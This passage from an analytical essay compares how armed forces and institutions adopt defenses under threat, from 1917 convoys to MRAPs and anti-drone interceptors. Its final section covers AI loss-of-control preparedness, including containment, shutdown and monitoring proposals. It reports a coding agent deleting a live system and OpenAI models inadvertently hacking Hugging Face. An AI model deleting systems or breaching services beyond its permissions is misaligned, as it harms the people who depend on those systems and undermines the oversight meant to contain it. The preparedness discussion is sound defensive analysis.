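Political scientists have explained such differences in several ways. In *The Sources of Military Doctrine* (1984), Barry Posen argued that armed services rarely reform themselves, because change threatens their routines and independence. In his account, they change after a defeat, or when a growing threat leads civilian leaders to intervene, often with the help of an unconventional officer who knows the technical details. Greater danger should therefore lead to faster change, if civilians see the danger and act.

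Prewar British air defense was one of Posen's main cases. The Strategy Bridge's *Innovation Determinants of the World's First Integrated Air Defense System* shows that interest in air defense rose and fell with fear of attack. In 1921, when France had the stronger bomber force, the statesman Arthur Balfour judged Britain more defenseless than ever. The government created an air defense command in 1925, but the Locarno treaty calmed relations that year and interest faded. It revived as the German air force grew. In 1937 Thomas Inskip, the minister who coordinated defense, overruled the RAF's preference for bombers and gave priority to fighters. Hugh Dowding, whom the RAF had passed over for its top post, was the kind of officer Posen had in mind.

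Fear influenced Inskip's choice of fighters over bombers, but fighters were also cheaper and quicker to build. Stephen Rosen objected in *Winning the Next War* (1991) that parts of the RAF's control system dated from the First World War, long before ministers intervened.

In Rosen's own theory, peacetime change comes from senior officers who create new career paths for younger ones, and it can take a generation. In war, services readily improve how they carry out familiar tasks, but they have trouble when they are measuring the wrong thing, because they keep seeing reports that they are doing well or should do more of the same. Before they can change, they have to choose a new measure of success and collect new information. Danger alone does not help them do this, and the war may end before they finish.

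The Admiralty of 1917 closely fits this description. It judged its methods by patrols and hunts, and its inflated count of shipping made losses look small. Convoys made sense only to officers who asked what proportion of ships arrived. In the gas war, by contrast, the army needed no new measure because it already counted its dead and sick.

Michael Horowitz, in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), emphasized capacity more than fear. In his theory, the spread of a new way of fighting depends on how much it costs and how much an organization must change to use it. Cheap methods that fit existing organizations should spread quickly. Rich states should adopt the expensive ones, and organizations that are young or used to experimenting should adopt the disruptive ones. A method that is both expensive and disruptive, such as carrier warfare, should spread slowly and to few countries.

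Horowitz tested this theory statistically and on historical cases. In his data, older militant groups were less likely than younger ones to adopt suicide bombing, a cheap but disruptive method, as the theory predicts. This is useful evidence about organizational habit, but the groups were choosing a form of attack, and most were not adopting it to save themselves from a known danger.

Most other tests compare a few cases in depth. In *Dying to Learn* (2021), Michael Hunzeker asked why the German army adapted to trench warfare faster than the British and French armies, which faced much the same conditions. He attributed the difference to how the armies organized command, training and the assessment of new methods. In *Dangerous Changes* (2022), Kendrick Kuo argued that a service with too many commitments and too few resources may gamble on a new method and become less effective. A count of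 fast and slow adoptions would miss such failures because it treats every adoption as a success.

The table gives a judgment of how well each theory explains the speed of adoption.

| Case | Posen: danger and civilian pressure | Rosen: the measure of success | Horowitz: cost and reorganization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convoys, 1917 | Partly: ministers pressed, but the admirals had nearly decided | Well: the navy had to start comparing losses with sailings | Partly: explains the slow extension, but not the lack of early trials |
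| American coast, 1942 | Partly: danger was limited, but civilians also delayed the blackout | Well: escort orders put sinking submarines first | Well: Canada already had the organization |
| British air defense, 1930s | Well: fear of Germany led ministers to intervene | Partly: the RAF had begun the work earlier | Partly: it was expensive and disruptive, yet took under five years |
| Gas masks, 1915–16 | Partly: danger helped, but no one had to overrule the army | Well: the army already counted gas casualties | Well: masks were simple to issue, and training took longer |
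| Magnetic mines, 1939–40 | Partly: danger helped, but the navy needed little persuading | Well: the navy already counted mined ships | Partly: each ship was cheap to fit, but the fleet needed a new organization |
| Window, 1942–43 | Partly: Churchill settled the question, but after a long wait | Poorly: the RAF already counted lost bombers | Poorly: the strips were cheap and easy to use |

Rosen's theory fits these cases best, but it also has the easiest test, because a researcher who knows the outcome can usually find some measure that a slow service was getting wrong. A fairer test would identify the faulty measure in advance and then predict the delay. Horowitz's theory is at a disadvantage because he wrote about whole ways of fighting, and most of these cases involve a single device. Posen correctly expects danger to matter, but civilian intervention, including Lloyd George's in 1917,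 seems to have sped up some decisions more than it caused them.

All three theories leave out the enemy's likely response, which was the main reason for withholding Window. They also do little to explain the slow integration of radar or the failures that Cohen and Gooch traced to divided organizations.

### What the quick cases had in common

Gas masks and degaussing suggest that forces act quickly when the harm is visible, the device is cheap and nobody has to reorganize much. Both cases fit reasonably well, since chlorine casualties and ships sinking in the Thames estuary were obvious, and soldiers with masks and captains with cables around their hulls did much the same jobs as before.

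Other cases do not fit. The American coastal blackout of 1942 met all three conditions but still came late in some towns. Britain held back Window, which also met them, for fifteen months. Convoys began in September 1939 even though they met none of the conditions. They were expensive and needed elaborate organization, and U-boats had not yet done much harm.

Reluctance to give something up explains the slow cases better than the price of the device does. Hotels and shops opposed the blackout because they stood to lose customers, and Fighter Command opposed Window because it stood to lose the use of its radar. The convoys of 1917 took destroyers away from patrols that admirals valued, and German air defense reform took control away from the air districts. Among the quick cases, degaussing competed for cable and shipyard time, but no commander had to give up ships or authority for it. Gas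 masks were uncomfortable for soldiers, but generals gave up nothing by issuing them.

Preparation explains why convoys began so quickly in 1939. By then the Admiralty had settled the argument over convoys, chosen the routes and trained the staff. Canada's coastal convoys and the information center in Hawaii had similar preparation. Degaussing also drew on prewar research, although the navy had neglected it. Gas masks are the main exception. The army had prepared nothing before Ypres, but its first defense, a piece of wet cloth, was simple enough to improvise.

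This explanation comes from the same few cases it explains, so their agreement with it is weak evidence, but it can be tested on other wars. It predicts that a defense will arrive late, even under severe losses, if adopting it means taking money, equipment or authority from someone who can object, and early if the preparation is done and no one with a veto has to give anything up.

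## Armored vehicles in Iraq and drone defenses in Ukraine and the Gulf

The wars since 2003 test that prediction on forces with large professional staffs and instant communications. The American forces even have offices solely for getting urgent equipment to troops. Auditors interviewed Marine generals about three years after the decisions, and reporters have covered drone defenses while the attacks were still happening. Their sources remember events better than Jellicoe and Lloyd George did in old age, but many of them still had a career or a war effort to protect.

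### A request that nobody refused

On February 17, 2005, Brigadier General Dennis Hejlik, the deputy commander of the Marines in western Iraq, signed an urgent request for 1,169 mine-resistant ambush protected vehicles, or MRAPs, to protect troops from mines and homemade bombs. An MRAP has a V-shaped hull that deflects a blast from below. The Humvee, the standard light vehicle, sits low and has a flat bottom, so it takes much more of the force.

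*Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008), the Department of Defense Inspector General's audit of what happened to the request, found that the Pentagon had known about the problem and the remedy for years. Rhodesia and South Africa had developed mine-resistant vehicles decades earlier. Such designs cut mine injuries by as much as 60 to 70 percent and almost eliminated deaths. A 1994 Army report on the American mission in Somalia called the Humvee a death trap against antitank mines, even with a protective kit. The kit could withstand less than 12 pounds of explosive, and about two-thirds of antivehicle mines weighed more than 13 pounds. In May 2001 the Army canceled a small purchase of mine-protected vehicles.

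The Marine office that buys equipment started early. After receiving a draft of Hejlik's request in November 2004, it asked manufacturers what they could supply, identified nine possible vendors, and planned to begin deliveries by March 2006. On March 29, 2005, mid-level officers proposed to a board of generals that MRAPs eventually become the standard vehicle. The assistant commandant, the second-highest officer in the Marine Corps, favored the idea and ordered a feasibility review. The auditors found no evidence that anyone carried it out.

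In June the commandant, General Michael Hagee, decided to replace every Marine Humvee in Iraq with the M1114, a factory-armored version. The Marines needed 1,809 of them, at a cost of about $415 million. The general commanding Marine forces in the Pacific told colleagues in reply that troops needed more than M1114s. But the Marine Corps Combat Development Command, which was supposed to prepare Hejlik's request for a decision, stopped work on it in August. At its last briefing, on August 8, it reported no problems and told the council responsible for such decisions that a solution was on the way. The request stayed open in a tracking system until an information technology specialist closed the entry on November 7, 2006.

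Hagee told the auditors that he had not meant to stop the request. Lieutenant General James Mattis, who headed the command, said he had ordered work to continue and did not know why his staff had prepared nothing for the council. The inspector general found no criminal negligence.

There were good arguments for the M1114. Its production line was already running, most bombs at that time struck vehicles from the side, and some of the few MRAPs already in Iraq were breaking down. Hejlik's order would also have cost around $700 million at the later price of about $600,000 per MRAP. If the council had heard these arguments and chosen the M1114 alone, the delay would have been a reasoned decision to wait. Instead, the delay came from an unfinished procedure, and the council never considered the choice.

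In July 2007, Hejlik himself wrote a memorandum supporting the 2005 M1114 decision. He also told the auditors that he had expected a new vehicle within two to five years, but they pointed out that his request described an immediate need and carried the highest priority. The request is better evidence of what he wanted in 2005, since by 2007 the delay had become an embarrassment.

Commanders in Iraq then went through the Joint Staff, which serves all the armed forces, asking for 185 MRAPs in May 2006 and 1,000 in July. The first contracts followed in November, six months after the May request, whereas the earlier route had produced nothing in 15 months. The greater danger may have helped, since insurgents were planting more bombs under roads that summer. Six months was not unusual for an urgent request. POGO, a watchdog group, describes an audit of 29 urgent Marine requests in which identifying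 and approving a solution alone took about six months on average.

On May 2, 2007, Defense Secretary Robert Gates made MRAPs the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, more than 26 months after Hejlik's request. By November 2008 the military had shipped 12,073 of them overseas. If all of those shipped after Gates's order, the average was about 670 a month. At that rate, Hejlik's whole request would have taken less than two months to fill. Industry could not have reached that rate immediately in 2005, but the contrast shows how much a single senior official could speed up procurement.

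### Whether the vehicles saved lives

The inspector general reported that a Marine in an MRAP was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured than one in an armored Humvee. The economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan came to a much less favorable conclusion in *The Cost-Effectiveness of Armored Tactical Wheeled Vehicles for Overseas US Army Operations* (2013). They used restricted Army data to study the switch from light vehicles to medium ones such as armored Humvees, and then from medium vehicles to heavy ones such as MRAPs.

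Medium armor reduced deaths in infantry units, at a cost of between $1.1 million and $24.6 million per life saved. The preferred estimates were below $7.5 million, the threshold used for good value. Medium armor did not reduce deaths in administrative and support units, and replacing medium vehicles with heavy ones brought little further benefit. Spending on heavy vehicles came to about $35 billion, according to *The Cost-Effectiveness of the Army’s Medium and Heavy Tactical Wheeled Vehicles*, slides from an earlier stage of the work (Rohlfs and Sullivan, 2010). To meet the $7.5 million threshold, the heavy vehicles would have had to save about 4,700 lives, more than the number of American troops who died in the Iraq war. Comparing them with Iraq deaths alone is harsh, because many of the vehicles later served in Afghanistan.

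The two economists also disputed the Pentagon's count of lives saved. In *The MRAP*, an article about their findings, they explain that officials counted all troops who had been inside MRAPs during attacks as lives saved. This wrongly assumes that everyone would have died in an armored Humvee.

Franz Gayl, a Marine Corps science adviser whose complaints had led to the audit, objected that the economists had not examined what killed the soldiers or compared survival across vehicle types. He preferred to count deaths per attack. Rohlfs and Sullivan argued in their reply that this measure does not account for how the vehicles changed when, where and how attacks happened.

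Suppose a unit loses ten soldiers in a month, five in vehicles and five on foot. If heavier vehicles cut deaths per attack by three-quarters, vehicle deaths fall to 1.25 and the total to 6.25. If the vehicles are also too bulky for side streets and must use roads with twice as many bombs, vehicle deaths rise to 2.5 and the total to 7.5. Gayl's measure would show a 75 percent improvement in both cases, although total deaths fell by only 38 percent in the first and 25 percent in the second.

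Counting total deaths is therefore the better way to judge a policy, but it makes a modest benefit harder to detect. The Army replaced medium vehicles with heavy ones mainly from late 2007 through 2008, when the fighting was subsiding. Breaking Defense (2012) reported the economists' view that the lull explained the drop in deaths that others had credited to MRAPs. The timing also means that their study provides little evidence about what 1,169 MRAPs would have done for Marines in 2006, when bombs under the road were becoming more common.

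By early 2005 the evidence strongly supported MRAPs for dangerous routes, but not for everyone. The latest surviving draft of a March 2005 staff paper recommended immediately buying limited numbers, and the general in the Pacific wanted a mixed fleet. Rohlfs and Sullivan themselves advised giving MRAPs to the units in the heaviest fighting. The Marines were therefore late in adopting a proven defense for those routes. The first contracts for large numbers came only in November 2006, and the Pentagon may then have bought far too many.

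### Ukraine's race against the Shahed

Unlike the United States in Iraq, Ukraine has been fighting for its survival since February 2022. *The Glaring Oversight in the US War Plan*, by Shuster and Youssef, reports that Iran sold Russia the designs for the Shahed drone in autumn 2022. The Shahed is a propeller-driven aircraft that dives into its target and explodes, and Russia now often launches several hundred in a night.

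Ukraine has tried several defenses against Shaheds and the smaller drones that attack soldiers and trucks near the front. Networks of microphones detect the Shahed's loud engine and track the drone across the country. Jammers disrupt satellite navigation or the radio link to the pilot. Nets over roads catch small drones before they reach a vehicle. The newest of these defenses is the interceptor drone, a small, fast aircraft that chases and destroys Shaheds.

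The microphones spread fastest. In the summer of 2024, less than two years after the first Shahed attacks, General James Hecker, who commanded American air forces in Europe, said the network had nearly 10,000 sensors. Nets did not cover long stretches of road until 2025, about two years after small attack drones became common. Jamming had seemed a better defense until Russia began controlling drones through long fiber-optic cables instead of radio links that could be jammed. It is hard to date when jamming came into wide use, because units improvised it and had to keep changing frequencies.

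Ukraine fielded its new interceptors in the summer of 2025, according to *Хегсет не хочет слышать слово "Украина"* (Shuster, 2026), a Russian translation of an article in The Atlantic. That was almost three years after the first Shahed attacks, but Ukraine spent most of that time developing interceptors that worked, so the delay is weak evidence of inertia. Money then limited production. A Ukrainian official told Axios that the country could afford to make only half of what its factories could produce (*U.S. dismissed Ukraine deal for anti-Iran drone tech last year*, 2026).

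Interceptor drones are appealing because of their price. Each costs $1,000, according to Livingstone (2026), *These are Ukraine’s $1,000 interceptor drones the Pentagon wants to buy*, while a Shahed costs between $20,000 and $50,000. A defender could lose ten interceptors for each Shahed and still spend less than the attacker. A defender firing $2 million missiles spends 40 to 100 times as much as the attacker even if every shot hits.

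A cheap interceptor is useful only as part of a system that gives its operator enough warning. Suppose sensors detect a drone R kilometers from its target, the crew beside the target takes t minutes to launch, the drone flies at u kilometers a minute and the interceptor at v. They meet at a distance from the target of

v × (R − u × t) ÷ (u + v).

A Shahed flies about 3 kilometers a minute. If sensors detect it 15 kilometers from its target and the crew needs two minutes to launch an interceptor that flies 5 kilometers a minute, the two meet 5.6 kilometers from the target. If the crew needs five minutes, the Shahed has already arrived. A jet-powered drone flying 6 kilometers a minute, detected at the same distance, would be only 3 kilometers away after two minutes. Russia has begun using jet-powered Shaheds. UNITED24 Media's *Pentagon Reportedly Ignored Calls to Use Ukrainian Interceptors*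 reports that in November 2026 Ukraine approved an interceptor that flies at 450 kilometers an hour, or 7.5 kilometers a minute. Even that interceptor, launched after two minutes, would meet the jet drone only 1.7 kilometers from the target. The defenders would need more distant sensors as well as a faster interceptor.

Nearly all the figures for these defenses come from people with a stake in how well they appear to work. Ukraine is selling interceptors abroad and wants Russia to think its defenses are strong, while Russia wants them to look weak. Neither side publishes how many drones each kind of defense engaged and missed, so outsiders can't calculate anything comparable to the loss rates for the convoys of 1917. Historians could correct the Admiralty's statistics after 1918 because they had the files, but the corresponding Ukrainian and Russian files will probably stay closed until well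 after the war ends.

### Russian bombers in the open

Satellites make aircraft shelters easier to check. Air forces have known since at least the Cold War that hardened shelters protect parked aircraft, and Russia had reason to use them early in this war because Ukraine attacked Engels, an important bomber base about 300 miles from the border, three times in December 2022.

According to TWZ's *Russia Is Building Huge Protective Shelters For Its Strategic Bombers*, Russia instead spread its aircraft out, put blast walls between them, parked discarded aircraft as decoys and painted the outlines of bombers on the concrete. By August 2023 crews at Engels were laying car tires on the wings to confuse missiles that recognize a target by its shape. Smaller jets got hardened shelters first, perhaps because their airfields were closer to Ukraine and within range of American missiles. The bombers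 stayed outside, although one of the main types has been out of production for decades.

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine launched short-range drones from hiding places near four Russian airfields in an operation called Spiderweb. The security service that ran the attack said it had destroyed or damaged 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated soon afterward that about 20 had been hit. The Moscow Times (2025) reported that by early July, satellite images of the Khalino air base near Kursk showed ten earth-covered bunkers, 12 uncovered concrete ones and eight hangar-like structures. The Saki base in occupied Crimea also had new shelters, but Euromaidan Press' *ISW* (2025) noted that analysts saw no such work at Dzhankoi, also in Crimea.

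Despite the timing, Russia seems to have been responding mainly to an older threat, with Spiderweb adding urgency. Work on large shelters at Engels reportedly began in April 2025, before the attack. Ukrinform's *Russia starts constructing aircraft shelters at military bases* lists 14 airfields where an analyst had seen construction, and none of the four that Spiderweb hit is among them, though the list may be incomplete. Most of the 14 are in Crimea or southern and western Russia, within reach of the drones and missiles that Ukraine had been using for years.

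On June 20, 2026, a satellite photographed at least 17 bomber-sized shelters still under construction at Engels, 42 months after the attacks of December 2022 and a year after Spiderweb. Concrete shelters can probably stop many drones but not a large cruise missile, and lighter sheet-metal shelters may only protect aircraft from small drones. Russia's losses of irreplaceable bombers threatened part of its nuclear forces, but not the state itself. The United States has also left most of its bombers unsheltered, including B-52s at Barksdale, a Louisiana base that unidentified drones have recently flown over.

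### An offer in August, a request in March

American forces had their own warning in January 2024, when a drone killed three soldiers at Tower 22, a base in Jordan. According to Stars and Stripes (2025), the Army's inquiry found that four months before the attack, the Army's headquarters for the Middle East had refused a request for a system that could shoot drones down. Only one was available, and troops in the United States needed it to train for deployment. The shortage was real, but the decision still put training ahead of protecting an exposed base. The headquarters also refused a request for a better radar.

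On August 18, 2025, President Volodymyr Zelensky offered interceptors to President Donald Trump at the White House. According to Axios, the Ukrainians showed a map of the Middle East, warned that Iran was improving the Shahed, and proposed "drone combat hubs" with radar and interceptors in Turkey, Jordan and the Gulf states. A Ukrainian official said Trump told his staff to work on it, but they did nothing. An American official explained, "We figured it was Zelensky being Zelensky."

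The offer was also a sales pitch. Ukraine wanted American investment in its factories, and its presentation promised help in building as many as 20 million weapons. Ukraine had fielded the new interceptors only that summer, so American officials had good reason to ask for a trial before buying. They had no such reason to reject advice because of who gave it, and doing so had also worked out badly for the Americans in 1942.

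The US Army in Europe in effect held the trial. Its officers in Wiesbaden, Germany, began training on the interceptors that autumn, and by December the Army had put them on bases in countries including Romania and Poland. The officers also circulated a report on how Ukraine used the interceptors and urged commanders in the Middle East to do the same. Shuster adds that on February 23, 2026, five days before the United States and Israel attacked Iran, the officers released a second report of about 12 pages with detailed instructions.

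On March 1 an Iranian Shahed drone struck an American operations center at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait and killed six soldiers. Two sources told CBS News that troops there had requested more drone defenses but never received them, and that the port had no American gun system for shooting down drones. Military officials dispute survivors' claims that leaders ignored warnings about the site, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A Pentagon spokesman said that American commanders had built the world's most extensive air defense over the Middle East.

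On March 5, four days after the deaths in Kuwait and 199 days after Zelensky's offer, the United States formally asked Ukraine for help. The next day it announced that it would send its own interceptor system, Merops. One American official called the earlier refusal the main tactical mistake before the war. The White House replied that Iranian attacks were down 90 percent because the United States was destroying Iran's missiles. Both could be true. Military Times (2026) quotes an analyst who thought attacking launch sites and factories made more sense than shooting down drones one at a time, and early American deaths were well below the 40 that planners had expected. But attacking launchers could not have had much effect by the second day, so the men at Port Shuaiba were still exposed.

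Most of the case against the Pentagon comes from officers who gave the warnings. Political Wire's *Pentagon Ignored Army's Warnings About Iran's Drones* (2026) quotes Shuster's report that several of them have since lost their jobs or had to retire early. The officers know what they sent and when, but they have reason to overstate what their advice would have achieved. The February report left five days, which was too short for it to matter. The December report left less than three months, about as long as the Army in Europe had needed to go from its first training to working interceptors. Accepting the August offer would have given the Pentagon six months, probably enough to protect at least some bases.

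The interceptors alone might not have helped. After the attack, the United States rushed 13,000 Merops drones to the region, but UNITED24 Media, summarizing The Atlantic, reports that the effort largely failed. Unlike the Philippines in 1941, the host countries had plenty of devices, but they were not ready to operate them and had no sensor network to find and track the Shaheds. General Christopher Donahue, who commanded the Army in Europe, also tried to move hundreds of interceptors from his own bases to the Gulf, but officers say Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth did not support him.

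Procurement rules may explain why American forces had so few cheap defenses of their own. Fortune (2026) describes a military that builds advanced weapons very well but struggles to build simple ones quickly, under a system that Congress and the Pentagon designed for good reasons. The rules cannot explain the refusal of August 2025, since the Army in Europe obtained Ukrainian interceptors within months under the same rules. *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm U.S. Air Defenses* (Turse, 2026) reports that by July 2026 the United States was short of interceptor missiles while Iran mixed drones with ballistic missiles to get through.

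### Buying and integrating in the Gulf

Iranian drones hit a Dubai skyscraper and several airports in the first weeks of the war, according to McDowell News' *Drone Learning Curve*. The Gulf states had the money to buy defenses, and by late April the United Arab Emirates had secured exclusive rights in the Gulf to interceptors from the Ukrainian company Skyfall, ahead of Saudi Arabia and Qatar. But Intelligence Online's *Abu Dhabi s'offre l'exclusivité des intercepteurs ukrainiens de Shahed* (2026) reports that there was a critical shortage of operators for the first deliveries and that the Emirates had not fully integrated the system. The exclusive deal may also have delayed defenses in neighboring states, which faced the same drones.

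Summarizing Bloomberg's reporting in *Мільярди на захист від дронів*, Shpodareva (2026) wrote that by September, governments in the region had announced or approved more than $5 billion in defense contracts since the war began. Some of these governments were studying Ukraine's layered defenses, which combine several methods so that one can catch what another misses. Much work remains between signing a contract and having a working defense, and the total does not show how much of the money went to cheap interceptors.

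The intervals below are not a ranking, because they start from different kinds of event. For example, the months for Ukraine are how long it took to invent a defense, while those for the Marines are how long it took to handle vehicles that manufacturers already sold.

| Defense | Starting point | Later point | Interval | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---:|---|
| Mine-resistant vehicles, US forces | Marine request, February 2005 | 12,073 shipped, November 2008 | 45 months | Deciding |
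| Bomber shelters at Engels | Attacks of December 2022 | 17 still under construction, June 2026 | 42 months | Probably deciding |
| Interceptors, Ukraine | First Shaheds, autumn 2022 | First fielded, summer 2025 | Almost 3 years | Developing the device |
| Interceptors, US Army in Europe | Fielded by Ukraine, summer 2025 | On some bases, December 2025 | Under 7 months | None clear |
| Interceptors, US forces in the Middle East | White House offer, August 2025 | Formal request to Ukraine, March 2026 | 6.5 months | Deciding, then integrating |
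| Interceptors, United Arab Emirates | First Iranian attacks, about March 2026 | First deliveries, by late April 2026 | About 2 months | Integrating |

These cases only partly support the prediction that defenses arrive late when someone with a veto has to give something up. MRAPs fit fairly well, because they competed with armored Humvees for money and attention. The prediction does not explain why the White House did not pursue the offer of interceptors, which were cheap and did not require any American commander to give up ships, aircraft or authority. The clearest difference between the two American commands was that the officers in Wiesbaden worked closely with Ukrainians and had a general who backed them.

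Preparing in advance has worked better. The United States changed its policy within four days of the attack on Kuwait, about as quickly as it filled the vacant posts in Hawaii's information center after the attack on Pearl Harbor. But the center in Hawaii was nearly ready before the attack, whereas in the Gulf nobody had built the sensor network or trained the operators.

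## How institutions have prepared for and responded to AI threats

No government or company has yet had to fight a rogue AI, so the evidence on how they would do it is indirect. Preparedness studies show what specialists think existing plans lack, and exercises show how people reason about an imaginary crisis. Accidents with AI systems show how organizations react to real failures, though none of those systems was fighting to survive. The encryption warnings of December 2026 come closest to a wartime shock, because AI had exposed a real weakness and a replacement was already available.

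### What the planners found missing

Planners use the term "loss of control" for a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and people can regain it only at great cost or not at all. The "Loss of Control Playbook" (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025), written for the safety group Apollo Research, found that officials have no definition they can act on. Even the two most widely backed definitions, in the International AI Safety Report and a European Union code of practice, differ on which outcomes count and how soon to expect them. Without an agreed threshold, an official may raise the alarm over a minor fault or overlook an early sign of something worse. Lieutenant Tyler faced a similar problem at Pearl Harbor, where he had no procedure for deciding which radar reports mattered.

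The playbook sorts events by how much harm they do and how hard they are to stop. A "deviation" causes too little damage to meet the US government's threshold for a national-level event. "Bounded" loss of control does great damage but people can still contain it, while "strict" loss of control ends in human extinction.

Detection is weak as well. For *Signals in the Noise* (2026), Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues interviewed 14 specialists in AI security, intelligence and related fields. They concluded that developers mostly test systems before release, and that too few people watch what the systems do afterward inside real organizations. The most promising place to look is the traffic to the few cloud companies that run the most capable models, because an agent that relies on such a model has to send its requests there. But the companies that can see this traffic are not the ones looking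 for dangerous AI. An agent running entirely on its owner's computers would also leave fewer traces. Nobody has confirmed a real case of loss of control, so these methods remain untested.

It is also unclear who would have the authority to act. *The need for crisis preparedness as an arm of AI governance*, an essay on an online forum, raises the question of who would decide that an AI incident had become an international emergency. China's national emergency plan of February 2025 does at least list AI security incidents alongside earthquakes and epidemics, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). That probably makes it easier to decide which officials are responsible, but it does not show that they have practiced a response.

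Researchers had been asking for such plans for some time. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024) examined whether the US government could detect and respond to urgent AI threats, including loss of control, and borrowed ideas from counterterrorism and pandemic planning. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, published by the research organization RAND, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) emphasized readiness within organizations and coordination between them. They also recommended better protection for model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI, since a stolen or escaped copy would be much harder to shut down.

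In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) found very little work on how to respond after people lose control of an AI, and proposed two steps. Containment cuts the AI off from what it needs, such as data centers, networks and electricity. Neutralization then removes the threat before anyone restores those services, because a surviving copy could otherwise start again.

For accidents, such as trading agents that drive one another out of control, Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit breakers like those that halt a falling stock market. Against an AI that deliberately resists, people would escalate, perhaps by isolating one system and then shutting down networks. In the worst case, they would turn off the power and accept catastrophic damage to prevent something worse.

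Gruetzemacher thinks circuit breakers would be politically easy to install now, while the severe measures need authorization at the highest level. Past cases also suggest that the severe measures would be harder to adopt, since defenses tended to come late when someone with a veto had to give something up, and a blackout would require everyone to give something up. Gruetzemacher partly answers this problem by proposing stronger food, medicine and power supplies, so that leaders would be less afraid to order a shutdown.

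The framework leaves out detection on the grounds that a response should work even when detection is poor. That is plausible for a circuit breaker that trips automatically, but few leaders would black out a country based on a doubtful report.

Most of these measures are not yet proven. Trading halts work on markets, but nobody has tried the equivalent against an AI that resists. A government that has not adopted these measures may be slow, but it isn't ignoring good evidence. The main exception is limiting what an AI system is allowed to do. Stix and colleagues recommend giving each system only the permissions its task requires, which has long been standard advice in computer security.

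### Exercises and early accidents

RAND has also run tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a simulated crisis as it unfolds. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four runs of a scenario called Robot Insurgency, part of a series about the "day after" artificial general intelligence arrives. Participants played the Principals Committee of the National Security Council, the cabinet-level group that advises the president in a crisis, and had to recommend a response for the US government.

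Running the scenario four times helps show whether different groups give the same advice. But the design mainly tests how people decide once someone has noticed the danger and called a meeting. The warning at Pearl Harbor never led to such a meeting. The players also give up nothing when they recommend a measure that would require sacrifices in practice.

Fighter Command's two years of trials with real aircraft exposed faults in sorting and plotting that a discussion would probably have missed. The equivalent for AI would be to time operators as they actually isolate a network or shut down a data center. A body of the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries, made a similar point about cyber defenses in June 2026. According to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*, the body told executives that "it is not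 enough to have controls" and that they must be confident the controls will work in a real incident.

In December 2025, according to Bollinger and colleagues, a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was assigned a routine bug. It chose to delete the live system and rebuild it as the most efficient fix, which caused a 13-hour outage. The agent was pursuing its assigned task, so it was not rogue. But it could delete the live system only because it had permission to, so the accident is a small example of people failing to apply a known precaution, limiting an agent's permissions, where it was needed.

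The second accident, which was closer to an attack, happened in July 2026, when OpenAI models inadvertently hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. OpenAI acknowledged in a report on August 26 that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the hack (Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The admission is credible because a company has little reason to exaggerate its own slowness. It is also a warning that responses can be slow even when, as in this case, a company directly controls the models and has strong reasons to stop them.

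### Replacing the internet's encryption

When a browser connects to a bank, the two computers must agree on a secret key over a line that others may be tapping. They use public-key cryptography, which relies on mathematical problems that are very hard to solve. A large enough quantum computer could solve the problems behind the older methods, so cryptographers have developed post-quantum methods based on different problems. In August 2024 the US standards agency, NIST, published its first post-quantum standards, including ML-KEM for agreeing on keys and ML-DSA for digital signatures, which show who sent a message or wrote a program.

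Waiting for the quantum computer to arrive would be too late. The US National Security Agency, or NSA, warns that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages to read when they can. Suppose an organization finishes switching in m years and its messages must stay secret for s years. The last message it sends under the old encryption then needs protection for m + s years from now. If someone can break that encryption in b years, the message stays secret long enough only if

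m + s ≤ b.

If an organization's secrets must last ten years, finishing the switch to new encryption in 2030 is soon enough only if nobody can break the old encryption before 2040. Switching faster does not protect messages that an adversary has already recorded.

Post-quantum key establishment has spread faster among browsers than among the servers that hold websites, because fewer parties had to act. Cloudflare, which relays traffic for many websites, found that support among browsers and similar software rose from under 3 percent at the start of 2024 to over 60 percent in February 2026. A few companies make most browsers and can update them all, so most users never had to decide anything. The servers have many different owners, and Ristic (2026) reported in *Post-quantum key establishment, ten years later* that only 11 percent of these servers were protected in August.

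Some web requests travel from the browser to Cloudflare and then to the website's own server. If the two shares were independent, about 7 percent of those requests (0.60 × 0.11) would have post-quantum protection all the way. The true figure may well be higher, because busy sites tend to upgrade first. F5, a networking company, found support at 42 percent of the 100 most popular websites but only 8.6 percent of the top million.

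Companies often had nobody in charge of the switch to quantum-resistant encryption. Pogorelec (2026), in *Nearly half of enterprises have no one leading PQC migration*, describes a survey by the security firm Axiad, which may have an interest in finding customers unprepared. Townsend (2026), in *Enterprises Struggle to Prepare for AI and Quantum Threats, PwC Says*, reports that 21 percent of leaders in a PwC survey said they were putting quantum-resistant measures in place. Old encryption is also hard to find. Kerner (2026), in *Post-quantum migration exposes what CIOs can’t see or change*, points to aging systems and to products that only the vendor can change.

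Post-quantum encryption was adopted slowly because thousands of organizations each had to make the change, and many had not assigned anyone to do it. Hardly anyone opposed it, so this delay doesn't fit the idea that defenses come late because someone with a veto would be worse off if they were adopted.

Digital signatures are further behind than key exchange, according to *MITRE PQC Capability Development Report* (Ivezic, 2026). An adversary gains less by recording signatures, since a forged one is mainly useful while computers still accept that type. But many devices use signatures to check their firmware, and the NSA warns that the method may be impossible to change after purchase. A device bought in 2026 and used for 15 years could rely on the old method until 2041.

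### December 2026

The first public signs that AI might speed up the danger came in the summer. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), published on July 28, described how researchers used an AI model to weaken a proposed post-quantum signature method and find a new attack on a shortened version of a common cipher. Neither result affected systems in use.

On December 2, NSA told the owners of the government's most sensitive networks to "immediately accelerate" their switch to post-quantum cryptography. NSA said in a joint statement with the White House cyber office and the civilian cybersecurity agency that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some encryption in use, but said it saw no "immediate and widespread threat." Eight large technology companies endorsed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography*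 (2026), but gave no date for their own work.

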